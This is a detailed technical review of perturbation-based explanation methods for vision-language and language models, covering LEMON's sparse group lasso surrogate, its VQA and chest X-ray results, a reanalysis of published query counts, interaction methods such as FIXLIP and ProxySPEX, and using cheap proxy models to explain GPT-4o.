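LEMON finds the intercept $w_0$ and the unit weights $w_j$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i\bigl(y_i-g(z_i)\bigr)^2+\lambda\Bigl[(1-\rho)\sum_{m=1}^{M}\tau_m L_m+\rho\sum_{j=1}^{K}|w_j|\Bigr]$$

where $y_i$ is the model's output for mask $z_i$, $g(z_i)$ is the surrogate's prediction, $\pi_i$ is that mask's closeness weight, and $L_m$ is the length of the list of weights for modality $m$. The first term is the weighted squared error, as in LIME. The two terms in brackets are penalties, and together they form the sparse group lasso. The number $\lambda$ sets their overall strength, and $\rho$ divides it between them.

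The last term, the lasso penalty, adds up the absolute values of all the weights. It grows at the same rate whether a weight is small or large, so a unit that barely improves the fit gets a weight of exactly zero.

The middle term is the group penalty. It uses the length of each modality's list of weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If one patch has a weight of 4 and the others have zero, giving a second patch a weight of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the lasso's sum but only about 0.001 to the length. The group penalty therefore does little to keep further units at zero once a modality is in use. If all the modality's weights are zero, though, the first small weight adds its full size to the length, so the penalty can keep the whole modality at zero. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso*, explain that the group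 penalty alone keeps either every member of a group or none, so they added the lasso penalty to select individual members as well.

The factor $\tau_m$ makes the group penalty larger for modalities with more units. It is the square root of the number of units, with a correction for modalities whose units the masks rarely switch on. Without $\tau_m$, a modality could gain an advantage just from having many units.

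The sparse group lasso reduces to the ordinary lasso when the whole penalty is on the lasso term, and to the pure group lasso when it is all on the group term (*Sparse group lasso and high dimensional multinomial classification*, 2012). Friedman and colleagues gave the two penalties equal strength in their simulation. Qin and colleagues chose $\rho = 0.9$ for both CLIP and LXMERT, which is much closer to the ordinary lasso.

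To estimate the effect of the remaining tenth, suppose the mask entries are uncorrelated and only one of an image's 16 patches matters. The ordinary lasso drops the image if that patch's weight before penalties is below a threshold. By Friedman and colleagues' formula for this case, LEMON's combination raises the threshold by 30%. For one relevant word out of five, the increase is 12%. The group penalty can therefore decide whether a modality is kept only when the evidence for that modality is already close to the threshold.

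The group penalty may have little effect in practice. Qin and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.004 for CLIP and 0.02 for LXMERT, which are light penalties if the outputs in the fit are on the same scale as the deletion scores, which average more than 1. Their coverage measure is at least 0.996 for text and 0.87 for images, which they take as a sign that LEMON does not produce short explanations by discarding a modality. They did not test LEMON without the group penalty ($\rho = 1$), so their results don't show whether it improves anything. That test would need no new model queries, because they could refit the surrogate to the same 800 outputs.

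Both penalties also shrink the weights they keep. LEMON can correct this with an optional last step, which holds the dropped units at zero and refits the others by ridge regression.

### Reading both scores from the same weights

Before fitting, LEMON rescales the mask entries so that each unit's entries vary equally, which makes the weights comparable. A unit's importance is then the absolute value of its weight, and a modality's importance is the length of its list of weights:

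$$a_j = |w_j|, \qquad A_m = L_m$$

This is what Qin and colleagues mean by a hierarchical explanation. One fit ranks the modalities and also the units within each.

They also report each modality's share of the total absolute weight, as in MM-SHAP. The two measures can rank the modalities differently. If four patches have a weight of 1 each and one word has a weight of 3, the lengths are 2 for the image and 3 for the text, so the text ranks first. By share, the image ranks first with 57%.

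The length also depends on how finely the user divides the input. If each of those four patches is split into four smaller ones, each with a quarter of the original weight, the image's share stays the same but its length falls from 2 to 1. The shares are also sensitive to scaling within a modality, so Qin and colleagues propose, as future work, adjusting the weights within each group before adding them up.

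Like MM-SHAP, LEMON can't separate an interaction from independent effects, so "disentangle" in the LEMON paper's abstract means something weaker than it does for DIME.

### Results on visual question answering

Qin and colleagues compared the three methods on questions from VQA v2. LEMON and DIME used 800 masks and the same superpixels, and MM-SHAP used its authors' recommended settings. Stability is the rank correlation between unit scores from repeated runs. Figures after ± are standard deviations across cases. The forward-call counts are as published.

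| Model | Method | AOPC (higher is better) | Stability | Units in the explanation | Forward calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | DIME | 1.279 ± 2.859 | 0.920 | 21.6 | 180,857 | 61.3 |
| CLIP | MM-SHAP | 0.757 ± 2.533 | 0.716 | 25.2 | 96,030 | 9.8 |
| CLIP | LEMON | 1.099 ± 2.838 | 0.679 | 20.0 | 2,714 | 7.5 |
| LXMERT | DIME | 1.412 ± 0.652 | 0.554 | 29.0 | 263,610 | 42.6 |
| LXMERT | MM-SHAP | 0.991 ± 0.483 | 0.688 | 25.5 | 103,622 | 30.7 |
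| LXMERT | LEMON | 1.373 ± 0.392 | 0.602 | 19.6 | 5,126 | 20.6 |

The paper's abstract gives a 35- to 67-fold reduction in evaluations, which holds only for CLIP. The same calculation for LXMERT gives a 20- to 51-fold reduction. The abstract also gives a running time 2 to 8 times shorter, relative to DIME. Compared with MM-SHAP, LEMON was only 1.3 times as fast on CLIP and 1.5 times as fast on LXMERT.

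DIME has the highest AOPC on both models, but its lead over LEMON is small compared with the variation between cases. The lead is 0.18 on CLIP, with a standard error of about 0.29, and 0.039 on LXMERT, with a standard error of about 0.05. These standard errors assume that there were 200 cases, which is probably right, and that the two methods' scores are independent. Chance could easily produce either lead, as well as LEMON's lead of 0.34 over MM-SHAP on CLIP, which has a standard error of 0.27. The only difference that is large relative to its standard error is on LXMERT, where MM-SHAP scores nearly nine standard errors below LEMON.

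A paired comparison, which uses the difference between the two methods' scores on each case, could be much more sensitive. If DIME's and LEMON's scores on CLIP had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the gap would fall to 0.09, and DIME's lead would be about twice that. Qin and colleagues report only the means and standard deviations, so the actual correlation is unknown.

Even the clear difference on LXMERT may come from how the methods divide the image rather than from the quality of their rankings. MM-SHAP uses a grid, usually of 16 patches, while LEMON and DIME use superpixels, and a deletion score depends on what each step removes. Ranking the same units with all three methods would settle this.

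On CLIP, the standard deviations are more than twice the means. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, about a third of them are below zero for each method. In those cases, removing the "most important" units raised CLIP's score on average. One reason may be that LEMON ranks units by the absolute value of their weights. For example, if three units in an additive model have weights of 3, −2 and 1, removing them in order of absolute weight gives cumulative drops of 3, 1 and 2, and an AOPC of 2. Removing the negative unit last gives drops of 3, 4 and 2, and an AOPC of 3. This can't be the only reason, because LEMON ranks units the same way on LXMERT, where negative scores must be rare.

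The problem should be worst when the method explains an answer that the model did not give. In one example from Qin and colleagues, the correct answer to a question about bad breath is "yes", but LXMERT answers "no", so most units have negative weights for "yes". LEMON highlighted the mouth and the toothbrushing, while DIME's highlighting shifted towards the hair and MM-SHAP's scores were diffuse. LEMON's map looks the most sensible, but a model that answers wrongly may well have relied on the wrong part of the image.

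LEMON is less stable than its deletion scores might suggest. Its rank correlation between runs is 0.68, which means that, with 20 units, a unit typically moves four to five places from one run to the next. DIME's correlation on CLIP is 0.92, or about two places. LIME was more stable still, at 0.985 when it explained the image alone and 0.953 for the text alone. On LXMERT, LEMON's stability falls between that of the other two multimodal methods.

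Qin and colleagues attribute the instability to the random masks and the sparse fit. When two units tend to have similar effects, a lasso may keep one in the first run and the other in the second. They suggest using more masks, taking the median of several runs, or refitting the surrogate to resampled data and keeping the units it selects consistently. Taking the median of five runs would require 4,000 queries. Resampling needs no new queries, but it adds no information about combinations of units that no mask in the sample contained.

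LEMON gives the shortest explanations, although its lead over DIME on CLIP is only 1.6 units. The paper also lists a benchmark on synthetic data with known attributions among its contributions, but the experiments cover only VQA v2 and a clinical dataset. Such a benchmark would have been a better test of LEMON's weights than VQA v2, where nobody knows which units the models relied on.

### What the forward-call counts measure

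As mentioned earlier, LEMON's forward-call figures look like readings from a counter that the program never reset. The number of calls should hardly vary when every case uses 800 masks, yet the published standard deviation is 57% of the mean. **The missing reset is an inference from the published figures, and Qin and colleagues do not report it.**

Suppose each explanation takes $c$ calls. The counter then reads $c$ after the first explanation, $2c$ after the second and $nc$ after the last. The readings have

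$$\text{mean} = \frac{c(n+1)}{2}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = c\sqrt{\frac{n^2-1}{12}}$$

For $n = 200$, the mean is $100.5c$ and the standard deviation is 0.574 times the mean. Qin and colleagues do not give the number of cases, but 200 would fit nine of the ten average unit counts in their results. Those nine are multiples of 0.005, as any average of whole numbers over 200 cases must be.

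| Method | Model | Published calls | Standard deviation divided by mean | Calls per explanation if the counter never reset | Milliseconds per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEMON | CLIP | 2,714 ± 1,559 | 0.574 | 27 | 278 |
| LEMON | LXMERT | 5,126 ± 2,944 | 0.574 | 51 | 404 |
| MM-SHAP | CLIP | 96,030 ± 55,043 | 0.573 | about 955 | 10 |
| MM-SHAP | LXMERT | 103,622 ± 59,532 | 0.575 | about 1,031 | 30 |
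| DIME | CLIP | 180,857 ± 103,489 | 0.572 | about 1,800 | 34 |
| DIME | LXMERT | 263,610 ± 151,440 | 0.574 | about 2,623 | 16 |
| LIME | CLIP | 323,634 ± 185,930 | 0.575 | about 3,220 | 16 |
| LIME | LXMERT | 3,447 ± 39 | 0.011 | 3,447 (as published) | 29 |

The two LIME rows are the best evidence. In the published figures, LIME made 94 times as many calls on CLIP as on LXMERT but took half as long. The LXMERT figure has almost no spread, so the counter apparently did reset in that experiment. If only the CLIP figure is corrected, the two counts become 3,220 and 3,447, as one would expect from the same method with similar settings.

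LEMON's corrected figures are also whole numbers to within 0.01, as expected for a method with a fixed number of masks. An arbitrary number would come that close about one time in a hundred, and the figures for both models do. The unimodal SHAP results on LXMERT look like LIME's, with a mean of 1,798 and a standard deviation of 10, but on CLIP the ratio is 0.41, which fits neither pattern.

If LEMON scored 800 masks in 27 calls, it must have batched them. Batches of 32 would take 25 calls, leaving two for something else, such as scoring the original input. The 51 calls on LXMERT are harder to explain, because Qin and colleagues give a batch size of 32 there too. The program may have used batches of 16, counted two calls per batch, or included a second run.

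Each MM-SHAP call seems to have held a single masked input. On CLIP, a LEMON call took 27 times as long as an MM-SHAP call. If each LEMON call held about 32 masked inputs and each MM-SHAP call held one, LEMON spent 9 milliseconds per masked input and MM-SHAP spent 10. The same calculation for LXMERT gives 26 and 30 milliseconds. If MM-SHAP's calls had also held 32 inputs, it would have had to score more than 30,000 masked inputs on CLIP in under ten seconds, about 30 times as fast as LEMON with the same model and type of graphics card.

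On this reading, MM-SHAP used about 19% more queries than LEMON on CLIP and 29% more on LXMERT. Its running times were 31% and 49% longer, which roughly agrees with the query counts. Someone who pays a provider for each masked input would save 16% to 22% by choosing LEMON over MM-SHAP, not the 95% or more that the published counts suggest. The comparison of deletion scores would also look fairer, because the two methods would have used similar numbers of queries.

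MM-SHAP's count is still higher than its usual sampling rule of $2p+1$ queries would give, since its explanations contain about 25 units and the rule gives only 51 queries for that many. According to SHAP's documentation, one cycle through the units takes $2(p+1)$ queries, and one of the library's interfaces runs ten cycles by default, or roughly 530 queries. Two such runs would take about 1,060, which is close to the 1,031 on LXMERT but further from the 955 on CLIP. Qin and colleagues repeated runs to measure stability, so their count may include a second run. If it does, a single MM-SHAP explanation took around 500 queries, fewer than LEMON's 800.

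DIME's number of queries remains unclear. With 800 masks for each modality, even two reference examples would require 3,200 queries, more than the corrected number of calls on either model. Either some of its calls must have contained several inputs, or the experiment must have divided the 800 masks between the modalities and used very few reference examples. The published counts can't be taken literally either, because DIME would have scored each LXMERT input in 0.16 milliseconds, about 160 times as fast as LEMON.

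The raw counter readings would show whether the first part of the inference is right. If they rise by 27 from each CLIP case to the next, the counter never reset, but if they vary between a few calls and more than 5,000, the published averages are real. Qin and colleagues wrote in their February 2026 preprint that they would release the code, which would also show whether the counter treats a batch as one call.

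The part about MM-SHAP is easier to check because Parcalabescu and Frank have released their scripts for CLIP and LXMERT. Someone could run the scripts on a few VQA questions with the recommended settings and log the number of masked inputs in each call. One input per call, with 500 to 1,000 inputs per explanation, would support the inference. Batches of 32 would refute it, and LEMON's advantage in queries over MM-SHAP would then be about as large as Qin and colleagues report.

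## Whether one surrogate works across fusion designs

Qin and colleagues suggest, based on LEMON's results on CLIP and LXMERT, that one surrogate that takes account of modalities can work for models with different fusion designs. LEMON uses the same procedure on both models but fits new weights for every prediction, even for two questions about the same photograph, and each fit takes its own 800 queries. Whether an explanation computed on one model holds for another is a separate question.

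Like LIME, the procedure runs on any model that accepts masked inputs and returns a score. The claim that one surrogate works across fusion designs means more than that only if the explanations stay about as good when the design changes.

### From CLIP to LXMERT

The best evidence that one surrogate works across fusion designs is the comparison with DIME, which had the highest AOPC on both models. LEMON's average AOPC was 86% of DIME's on CLIP and 97% on LXMERT, although the difference between these percentages could be noise. Comparing LEMON's AOPC on the two models directly would be misleading, because the range of possible scores differs between models.

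LEMON did worse on LXMERT in stability and in image coverage, which is a check that the explanation has not dropped the image.

| Method | Image coverage, CLIP | Image coverage, LXMERT | Stability, CLIP | Stability, LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEMON | 0.962 | 0.871 | 0.679 | 0.602 |
| DIME | 0.969 | 0.772 | 0.920 | 0.554 |
| MM-SHAP | 0.896 | 0.961 | 0.716 | 0.688 |

Assuming 200 cases per model, LEMON's coverage fell by about 13 standard errors and its stability by about five, so chance is unlikely to explain either drop. DIME fell further on both measures. MM-SHAP's coverage rose and its stability changed little.

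Fusion design may not be the cause, because the CLIP and LXMERT experiments also differed in text input and penalty strength. CLIP receives a candidate answer along with the question, while LXMERT receives only the question. Qin and colleagues used a penalty five times as strong on LXMERT, with $\lambda$ at 0.02 instead of 0.004. A stronger penalty sets more weights to zero, which could lower image coverage regardless of fusion design.

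This kind of surrogate unavoidably needs some retuning. If one model's outputs are five times as large as another's, $\lambda$ has to be five times as large to select the same units. But CLIP's deletion scores vary much more than LXMERT's, so by this reasoning LXMERT should need a smaller $\lambda$, not a larger one, if the fit used outputs on the same scale.

Qin and colleagues chose these settings by grid search on held-out data, separately for each model and dataset. With 50 held-out examples, for instance, at 800 queries each, this would take 40,000 queries before the first explanation. Cross-validation could instead choose $\lambda$ for each prediction without extra queries, by fitting the surrogate to some of the 800 outputs and testing it on the rest. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) sets the penalty of an ordinary lasso this way. Choosing $\lambda$ by cross-validation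 would also strengthen the claim of transfer, because nobody would have to adjust the method to each model by hand.

### A chest X-ray model with three modalities

The third model in the LEMON experiments is CaMCheX, which is designed to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays. *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (Sloan, Simpson and Mirmehdi, 2025) describes the model, and Sloan and Mirmehdi also co-wrote the LEMON paper. CaMCheX has separate image encoders for frontal and side views, and a transformer combines the image features with the reason for the examination, the patient's history and vital signs. Qin and colleagues used a version that takes one frontal X-ray, clinical text and vital signs, and they explained the raw score for one finding at a time.

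They compared LEMON's image explanations with the ellipses radiologists drew around abnormalities in the REFLACX dataset. The shares below are averages, and the last two columns are medians.

| Finding | Cases | Image share | Text share | Vital signs share | Contrast score | Weight inside the ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24 | 68% | 26% | 6% | 2.29 | 41% |
| Enlarged heart | 11 | 75% | 19% | 6% | 2.48 | 43% |
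| Fluid around the lungs | 5 | 83% | 12% | 5% | 2.32 | 63% |
| Partly collapsed lung | 5 | 63% | 31% | 6% | 1.21 | 24% |

The contrast score is based on how much more strongly the explanation highlights the area inside the ellipse than outside it. This difference is compared with the differences for the same ellipse shifted to random positions. A score of 2 means the difference is two standard deviations above the average for the shifted ellipses. Qin and colleagues treat 2 as the threshold for good alignment, and the explanations for collapsed lungs scored below it.

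Two other measures gave better results but are more lenient. In the median case, the eight highest-scoring regions covered 97% of the marked area. In 23 of the 24 cases, at least one of those eight regions had a tenth or more of its area inside an ellipse. Eight regions can make up a large part of an X-ray, so even a poor explanation might score well on both.

The selection of cases also favoured agreement. Qin and colleagues included a finding only if CaMCheX gave it a probability of at least 0.7 and a radiologist had marked it with high certainty, which excluded the model's false alarms. The heart is also in roughly the same place in every frontal X-ray, so an explanation that always highlighted the middle of the chest would match many of the ellipses for enlarged hearts, whatever the model relied on. Comparing each explanation with ellipses from other patients who had the same finding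 would be a harder test than shifting the ellipse at random.

The CaMCheX results show that LEMON runs on three modalities without multiplying the number of queries, which DIME would have to do, and that its image weights often fall where radiologists look. Because the results include neither deletion scores nor a second explanation method, they do not show that the explanations are faithful to CaMCheX.

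The three remaining cases were of edema, fluid in the lungs. The published averages imply that text had roughly two thirds of the weight in these cases and the image about a quarter. In one case, the clinical text already contained the word "edema", and LEMON gave this word more than 100 times the weight of any other. If that is right, the model's prediction came partly from a diagnosis already written in the text. A single query with the word removed would test this.

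### Matching words to regions

An additive surrogate can rank units well and still miss how a model combines them. Suppose a photograph shows a banana (A) and a cat (B), and the caption contains the words "banana" (C) and "cat" (D). One model matches them correctly, and another matches each word with the wrong object:

$$f_{\text{right}} = AC + BD, \qquad f_{\text{wrong}} = AD + BC$$

If masks keep each unit half the time, the best additive surrogate gives every unit a weight of 0.5 in both models. The two explanations are identical, and both have an $R^2$ of 0.67, so $R^2$ doesn't reveal that the models do opposite things.

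The problem has little effect on the deletion score. With four equal weights, the order of removal is arbitrary, and the average AOPC is 1.67. The best order, which breaks both matches in the first two steps, scores 1.75. LEMON's AOPC can therefore be close to DIME's even if LEMON leaves out which word goes with which region.

CLIP has this problem too, although it combines its modalities only at the end. It computes its score by multiplying each number in the image vector by the corresponding number in the text vector and adding the products, so the effect of a word depends on the image. A late-fusion model is additive only if its last step adds the modalities' contributions instead of multiplying them.

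### FIXLIP: a weight for every pair

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, extend the surrogate with a weight for each pair of units. Their method, FIXLIP, is for models that measure the similarity of an image and a text, such as CLIP and Google's SigLIP. It fits

$$g(z) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij} z_i z_j$$

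For the correct model above, the fit is exact, with $w_{AC} = w_{BD} = 1$ and all other weights zero. For the wrong model, $w_{AD}$ and $w_{BC}$ are 1 instead.

FIXLIP's masks keep each unit with a probability $p$ that the user chooses. At $p = 0.5$, every mask is equally likely. A higher value produces masks closer to the original input, which are less unfamiliar to the model. The pairwise explanation also converts back into one score per unit:

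$$s_i = w_i + p\sum_{j \ne i} w_{ij}$$

In the earlier model $3AC + B + 0.5D$, this gives A a score of 1.5 at $p = 0.5$, the same as the additive fit, and 2.1 at $p = 0.7$. As $p$ approaches 1, the score approaches 3, which is the effect of removing A from the intact input.

The number of weights grows quickly as units are added. For a version of CLIP with 196 image patches, a 30-token text gives 25,425 pairs. Baniecki and colleagues reduce this by either ranking single units first and fitting pairs only among the top 72, which leaves 2,556 pairs, or fitting only the 5,880 patch–token pairs. With 16 patches and five words, as in the umbrella example, a surrogate with all the single weights and only the patch–word pairs would have 102 unknowns, so LEMON's 800 recorded outputs would be enough to fit it without new queries.

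### FIXLIP's insertion and deletion results

Baniecki and colleagues tested FIXLIP on the 1,000 pairs of photographs and captions that CLIP scored as most similar. They measured the area between the insertion and deletion curves, where larger is better. FIXLIP did better than both additive methods and XCLIP. XCLIP scores only the pairs linking a patch to a word, and Baniecki and colleagues think its rankings were poor because it leaves out the effects of single units and of pairs within one modality. FIXLIP was more faithful with $p = 0.7$ over the first half of the deletions and with $p = 0.3$ over the second half. Its faithfulness declined as the number of units grew.

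FIXLIP has an advantage in this test because it does not have to produce one ranking. For each number of units to keep, a search picks the best set according to the surrogate, and the best set of five need not contain the best set of four. An additive explanation always gives nested sets. Some of FIXLIP's lead may therefore come from this freedom, which doesn't help someone who wants a single list of important units. FIXLIP also used about two million scores per explanation in its main experiments, so we can infer little from the results about how it would do with LEMON's 800 scores.

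A second test directly measured whether words were matched to the right objects. Baniecki and colleagues combined four photographs of different objects into one image and named between one and four of the objects in the text. They checked whether each word had positive interactions with the object it named and negative interactions with the others. Random interaction scores would get 0.25 on this test.

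| Method | One object named | Two objects named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (additive, uses gradients) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values (additive) | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| FIXLIP, $p = 0.5$ | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The additive methods give each patch one score that applies to every word, so they could not match words to regions when the text named several objects. XCLIP was best at this matching even though it ranked units poorly in the insertion and deletion test, so the two abilities are separate.

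The pair weights can reveal errors that a heatmap would not. In one example, CLIP's strongest interaction was between the text token "doll" and an image patch showing the word "dollar". An additive explanation could have highlighted both without showing the interaction between them.

### How strong the interactions are

If a model's modalities hardly interact, an additive surrogate loses little. Wenderoth and colleagues measured these interactions with InterSHAP, which treats each modality as a single unit. They trained small networks of the same type on the same data, which described cells by their RNA and proteins. Interactions accounted for 1.9% of the model's behaviour when the network combined the modalities at its input, 1.5% when it combined them in the middle, and 0.4% just before the output.

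This is close to a controlled test of fusion design, but the task affected the interaction share more than the design did. On intensive-care records, one type of model had an interaction share of 1.2% when it predicted a group of diagnoses and 11.0% when it predicted mortality. The training objective also affects the share. In *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning*, an objective that encourages interactions raised it from 5.78% to 7.32% on one dataset and from 1.34% to 2.54% on another.

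InterSHAP may underestimate interactions in models that match one modality with another. Its dataset-wide version averages the signed interactions over all examples before taking the absolute value. If a matching caption raises the model's score by 2 and a mismatched one lowers it by 2, the average is zero. Wenderoth and colleagues chose this averaging to keep opposing effects from inflating the InterSHAP score. They also offer a version that computes the interaction share for each example separately.

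*MultiSHAP* looks for the particular patch and word that interact. For a random set $S$ of visible units that contains neither patch $i$ nor word $j$, it computes

$$(f_{11} - f_{01}) - (f_{10} - f_{00})$$

and averages the result over many such sets. Here $f_{11}$ is the output with both the patch and the word added to $S$, $f_{10}$ with only the patch, $f_{01}$ with only the word, and $f_{00}$ with neither. The first bracket is the patch's effect when the word is visible, and the second is its effect when the word is hidden. The difference is zero if the patch and the word contribute independently. The first of the four outputs is informative only about one pair, whereas FIXLIP's regression uses every output to estimate all the pair weights. With 49 patches, ten words and 128 random sets, the method takes about 20,000 queries even if the program stores and reuses outputs. On a laptop, an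 explanation of ViLT, a 2021 model that processes patches and words in one transformer, took 70 seconds.

*MultiSHAP* reports that positive interactions made up 51.5% of the total interaction strength for ViLT on VQA v2 and 55.8% for CLIP on MSCOCO captions. Pure sampling noise would give 50%, because errors are as likely to be positive as negative. The ViLT figure is therefore weak evidence that the method measured anything about how ViLT combines words and images. Repeating the explanations with more random sets would help, because it would reduce the noise without shrinking real interactions.

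### The number of queries needed to find interactions

Interactions can also involve three or more units, and there are soon too many combinations to test them all. SPEX needs about 20,000 queries to find interactions of up to five units among 100. ProxySPEX, a later method by Butler and colleagues, needs about a tenth as many.

ProxySPEX exploits the fact that when a group of units has a strong interaction in a model's output, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. In tests on film reviews and image captions, this held for more than 80% of the smaller groups formed by leaving out one unit. ProxySPEX first queries the model on random masks. It then fits boosted decision trees, a series of small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, and extracts the interactions from them. Trees suit this pattern because each split builds on the splits above it.

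Butler and colleagues set the number of queries to $\alpha K \log_2 K$ for $K$ units and tried values of $\alpha$ from 2 to 8. At $\alpha = 8$, this is about 5,300 queries for 100 units and 740 for the 21 units of the umbrella example, slightly fewer than LEMON uses. But the inputs in their experiments had at least 60 units, so it is uncertain whether ProxySPEX works as well on small inputs.

In tests on DistilBERT (a small language model), two Llama 3 models and CLIP, ProxySPEX reproduced the outputs on masked inputs about 15% to 25% better than an additive lasso, as measured by $R^2$. ProxySPEX kept improving as the number of queries grew, even after the lasso had stopped. Removing the units that ProxySPEX selected also changed the output over 20% more than removing those the lasso selected. Like FIXLIP, ProxySPEX could choose a new set of units for each number of removals.

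These results weaken the case for using one additive surrogate for every architecture. The lasso's limit appeared both in language models, which process a single modality, and in CLIP. More queries would not remove it, because the surrogate has no terms for the missing interactions.

### How separate encoders save computation

Fusion design has a much clearer effect on computing time. CLIP encodes images and texts independently, so a program can encode 64 masked images and 64 masked texts in 128 encoder passes, then quickly compare every image with every text to get 64 × 64 = 4,096 scores. For SigLIP-2, Baniecki and colleagues found that this approach made running the model more than 20 times faster and the whole explanation about five times faster.

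This reduction in queries depends on access to the embeddings, the vectors the encoders produce. If a provider returns only the similarity of one image and one text per query, the same 4,096 scores take 4,096 queries.

The scores are also less informative than those from 4,096 independently masked pairs, because each masked image appears in 64 of them. According to an analysis by Baniecki and colleagues, such a grid estimates the surrogate's average error at best as precisely as 4,096 independent pairs, and at worst about as precisely as 64, which would take the same 128 encoder passes. The user therefore risks little by computing the whole grid, but should not treat it as 4,096 independent samples.

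DIME would benefit even more, because with 100 reference examples and 1,000 masks per modality it needs 200,000 scores. For CLIP, a program could compute them all from 2,200 encoder passes, one for each of the 2,000 masked inputs and the 200 reference photographs and questions.

LXMERT doesn't allow this saving because its cross-attention layers mix the two modalities. Changing either the image mask or the text mask means running those layers again, so 4,096 combinations take 4,096 queries.

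Models like LLaVA fall in between. In their single sequence of image tokens and text, each token receives information only from earlier ones, as Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues explain in *DEX-AR* (2026). If the image comes first, its tokens' internal states do not depend on the question, so whoever runs the model can store them and reuse them for 64 masked versions of the question. This saves only the image's part of the computation, because the language model still has to process each version of the question for each masked image.

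### Tests on current vision-language models

Most of this evidence comes from older models or from models that only score a given text. Qin and colleagues tested LEMON on CLIP, LXMERT and CaMCheX, but not on LLaVA, which they mention as an example of a modern architecture. The newest model in the FIXLIP experiments, SigLIP-2, dates from 2025, but it measures similarity and does not write answers.

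Shapley methods have come closest to a test on models that generate their answers. Parcalabescu and Frank applied MM-SHAP to models based on LLaVA, and Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues compared their faster network with KernelSHAP. *GLIMPSE* (2025) describes PixelSHAP, which masks whole objects in the image, but calls it computationally intensive. The paper also argues that masking is impractical for long answers because the number of forward passes grows with image resolution and text length.

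That objection is too strong for methods that use large units. The number of queries depends on how many units the user defines, so a higher-resolution photograph divided into the same 16 patches needs no more queries, although each query may take longer. One forward pass can also score a long answer if the model can return the probability of a given text, but some interfaces return probabilities only for newly generated text.

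Yuan and colleagues did run deletion tests on current models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. Their method, VTRACE, uses the model's internals, but one baseline, ReAGent, alters the input and measures the change in the output. On a set of visual questions with Qwen3-VL-8B, ReAGent came last of eight methods when image and text tokens were ranked together. Its deletion area was 0.325, compared with 0.180 for VTRACE (lower is better). However, ReAGent does not fit a surrogate, so this result is little evidence of how LEMON would perform.

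Yuan and colleagues also found that when existing methods ranked image and text tokens together, text tended to outrank the image. In one case the model correctly counted two dogs, yet two of the methods put no image patch among the ten most important tokens. A joint surrogate could share this bias. VTRACE corrects for it by measuring the likelihood of the answer with everything visible, with the image hidden, with the text hidden and with both hidden. It then rescales the image scores so that each modality's total matches its measured effect.

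This correction uses only the model's outputs, so LEMON could adopt it for about four more queries per explanation. Testing LEMON on an open model such as Qwen3-VL would also be feasible. Explaining 200 predictions would take 160,000 queries. Researchers could fit both an additive and a pairwise surrogate to the same outputs, then compare the two surrogates' deletion curves.

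## Explaining an expensive model through a cheaper one

Explaining a commercial language model can cost far more than using it, because each explanation takes hundreds or thousands of queries. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes running LIME or KernelSHAP on a cheap "proxy" model and using the result to explain the expensive one. This works only if two models that give the same answer also rely on the same parts of the input.

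### What it costs to explain GPT-4o

Liu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to shorten a long prompt by removing the worked examples that matter least. At 1,000 queries per explanation, explaining GPT-4o's answers to 50 test questions takes 50,000 queries and costs over 100 dollars, which may be more than the shorter prompt ever saves. At GPT-4o's input price of 2.50 dollars per million tokens, that works out to about 800 tokens per query and two dollars per explanation.

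Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, costs $0.07 per million input tokens. The same explanation would cost less than six cents, or only the electricity if the user runs the model on a home graphics card. An open model also returns probabilities, which some commercial interfaces do not provide.

### Two checks on the proxy

The user runs the first check once per task. It compares two explanations of the same input, one from the proxy and one from the expensive model. Each explanation is a local surrogate, and its fidelity $q$ is the share of masked inputs on which it correctly predicts the expensive model's answer. For input $x_i$, the check computes

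$$d_i = q_{\text{proxy}}(x_i) - 0.9\,q_{\text{own}}(x_i)$$

where $q_{\text{own}}$ is the fidelity of the expensive model's own explanation. If the average of $d_i$ is positive, the proxy keeps at least 90% of the fidelity. After each of the first $n$ inputs, the check updates a 95% confidence interval for this average:

$$\bar{d} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the mean difference so far, $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences, and $t$ comes from the t-distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The proxy passes if the interval is entirely above zero and fails if it is entirely below zero. Otherwise the user adds another input. A proxy that still has no result after 50 inputs also fails. For example, if ten inputs give a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.06, the interval runs from 0.007 to 0.093 and the proxy passes.

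Recomputing the interval after every input makes it more likely to lie above zero at some point by chance, so the true error rate is higher than the nominal one.

The second check applies to each new input. The user runs both models on the input and accepts the proxy's explanation only if their answers match. If the answers differ, the user makes the additional queries needed to explain the expensive model directly.

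The first check is costly because it requires the expensive model's outputs on 1,000 masked versions of each input. If it needs all 50 inputs, it costs the same 100 dollars as the original example. The check also produces direct explanations for those inputs, but the savings begin only with the 51st. Trying several proxies adds little to the cost, because the program stores and reuses the expensive model's outputs.

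### How much the proxies saved

Liu and colleagues tested 12 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3, seven Qwen 2.5 models and two Llama 3.1 models. The three main tasks were judging the sentiment of 2,210 sentences, answering 1,321 multiple-choice questions from five school subjects, and writing short answers to 200 factual questions. They scored each written answer by how similar its meaning was to that of the original answer. The experiments cost about $20,000 in API fees.

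The table shows how many times cheaper it was to explain GPT-4o through the best proxy than directly. The cost of using the proxy includes screening and direct explanations where the models disagreed.

| Task | LIME, proxy at API prices | LIME, proxy run locally | KernelSHAP, proxy at API prices | KernelSHAP, proxy run locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 10.3 | 14.2 | 10.3 | 14.2 |
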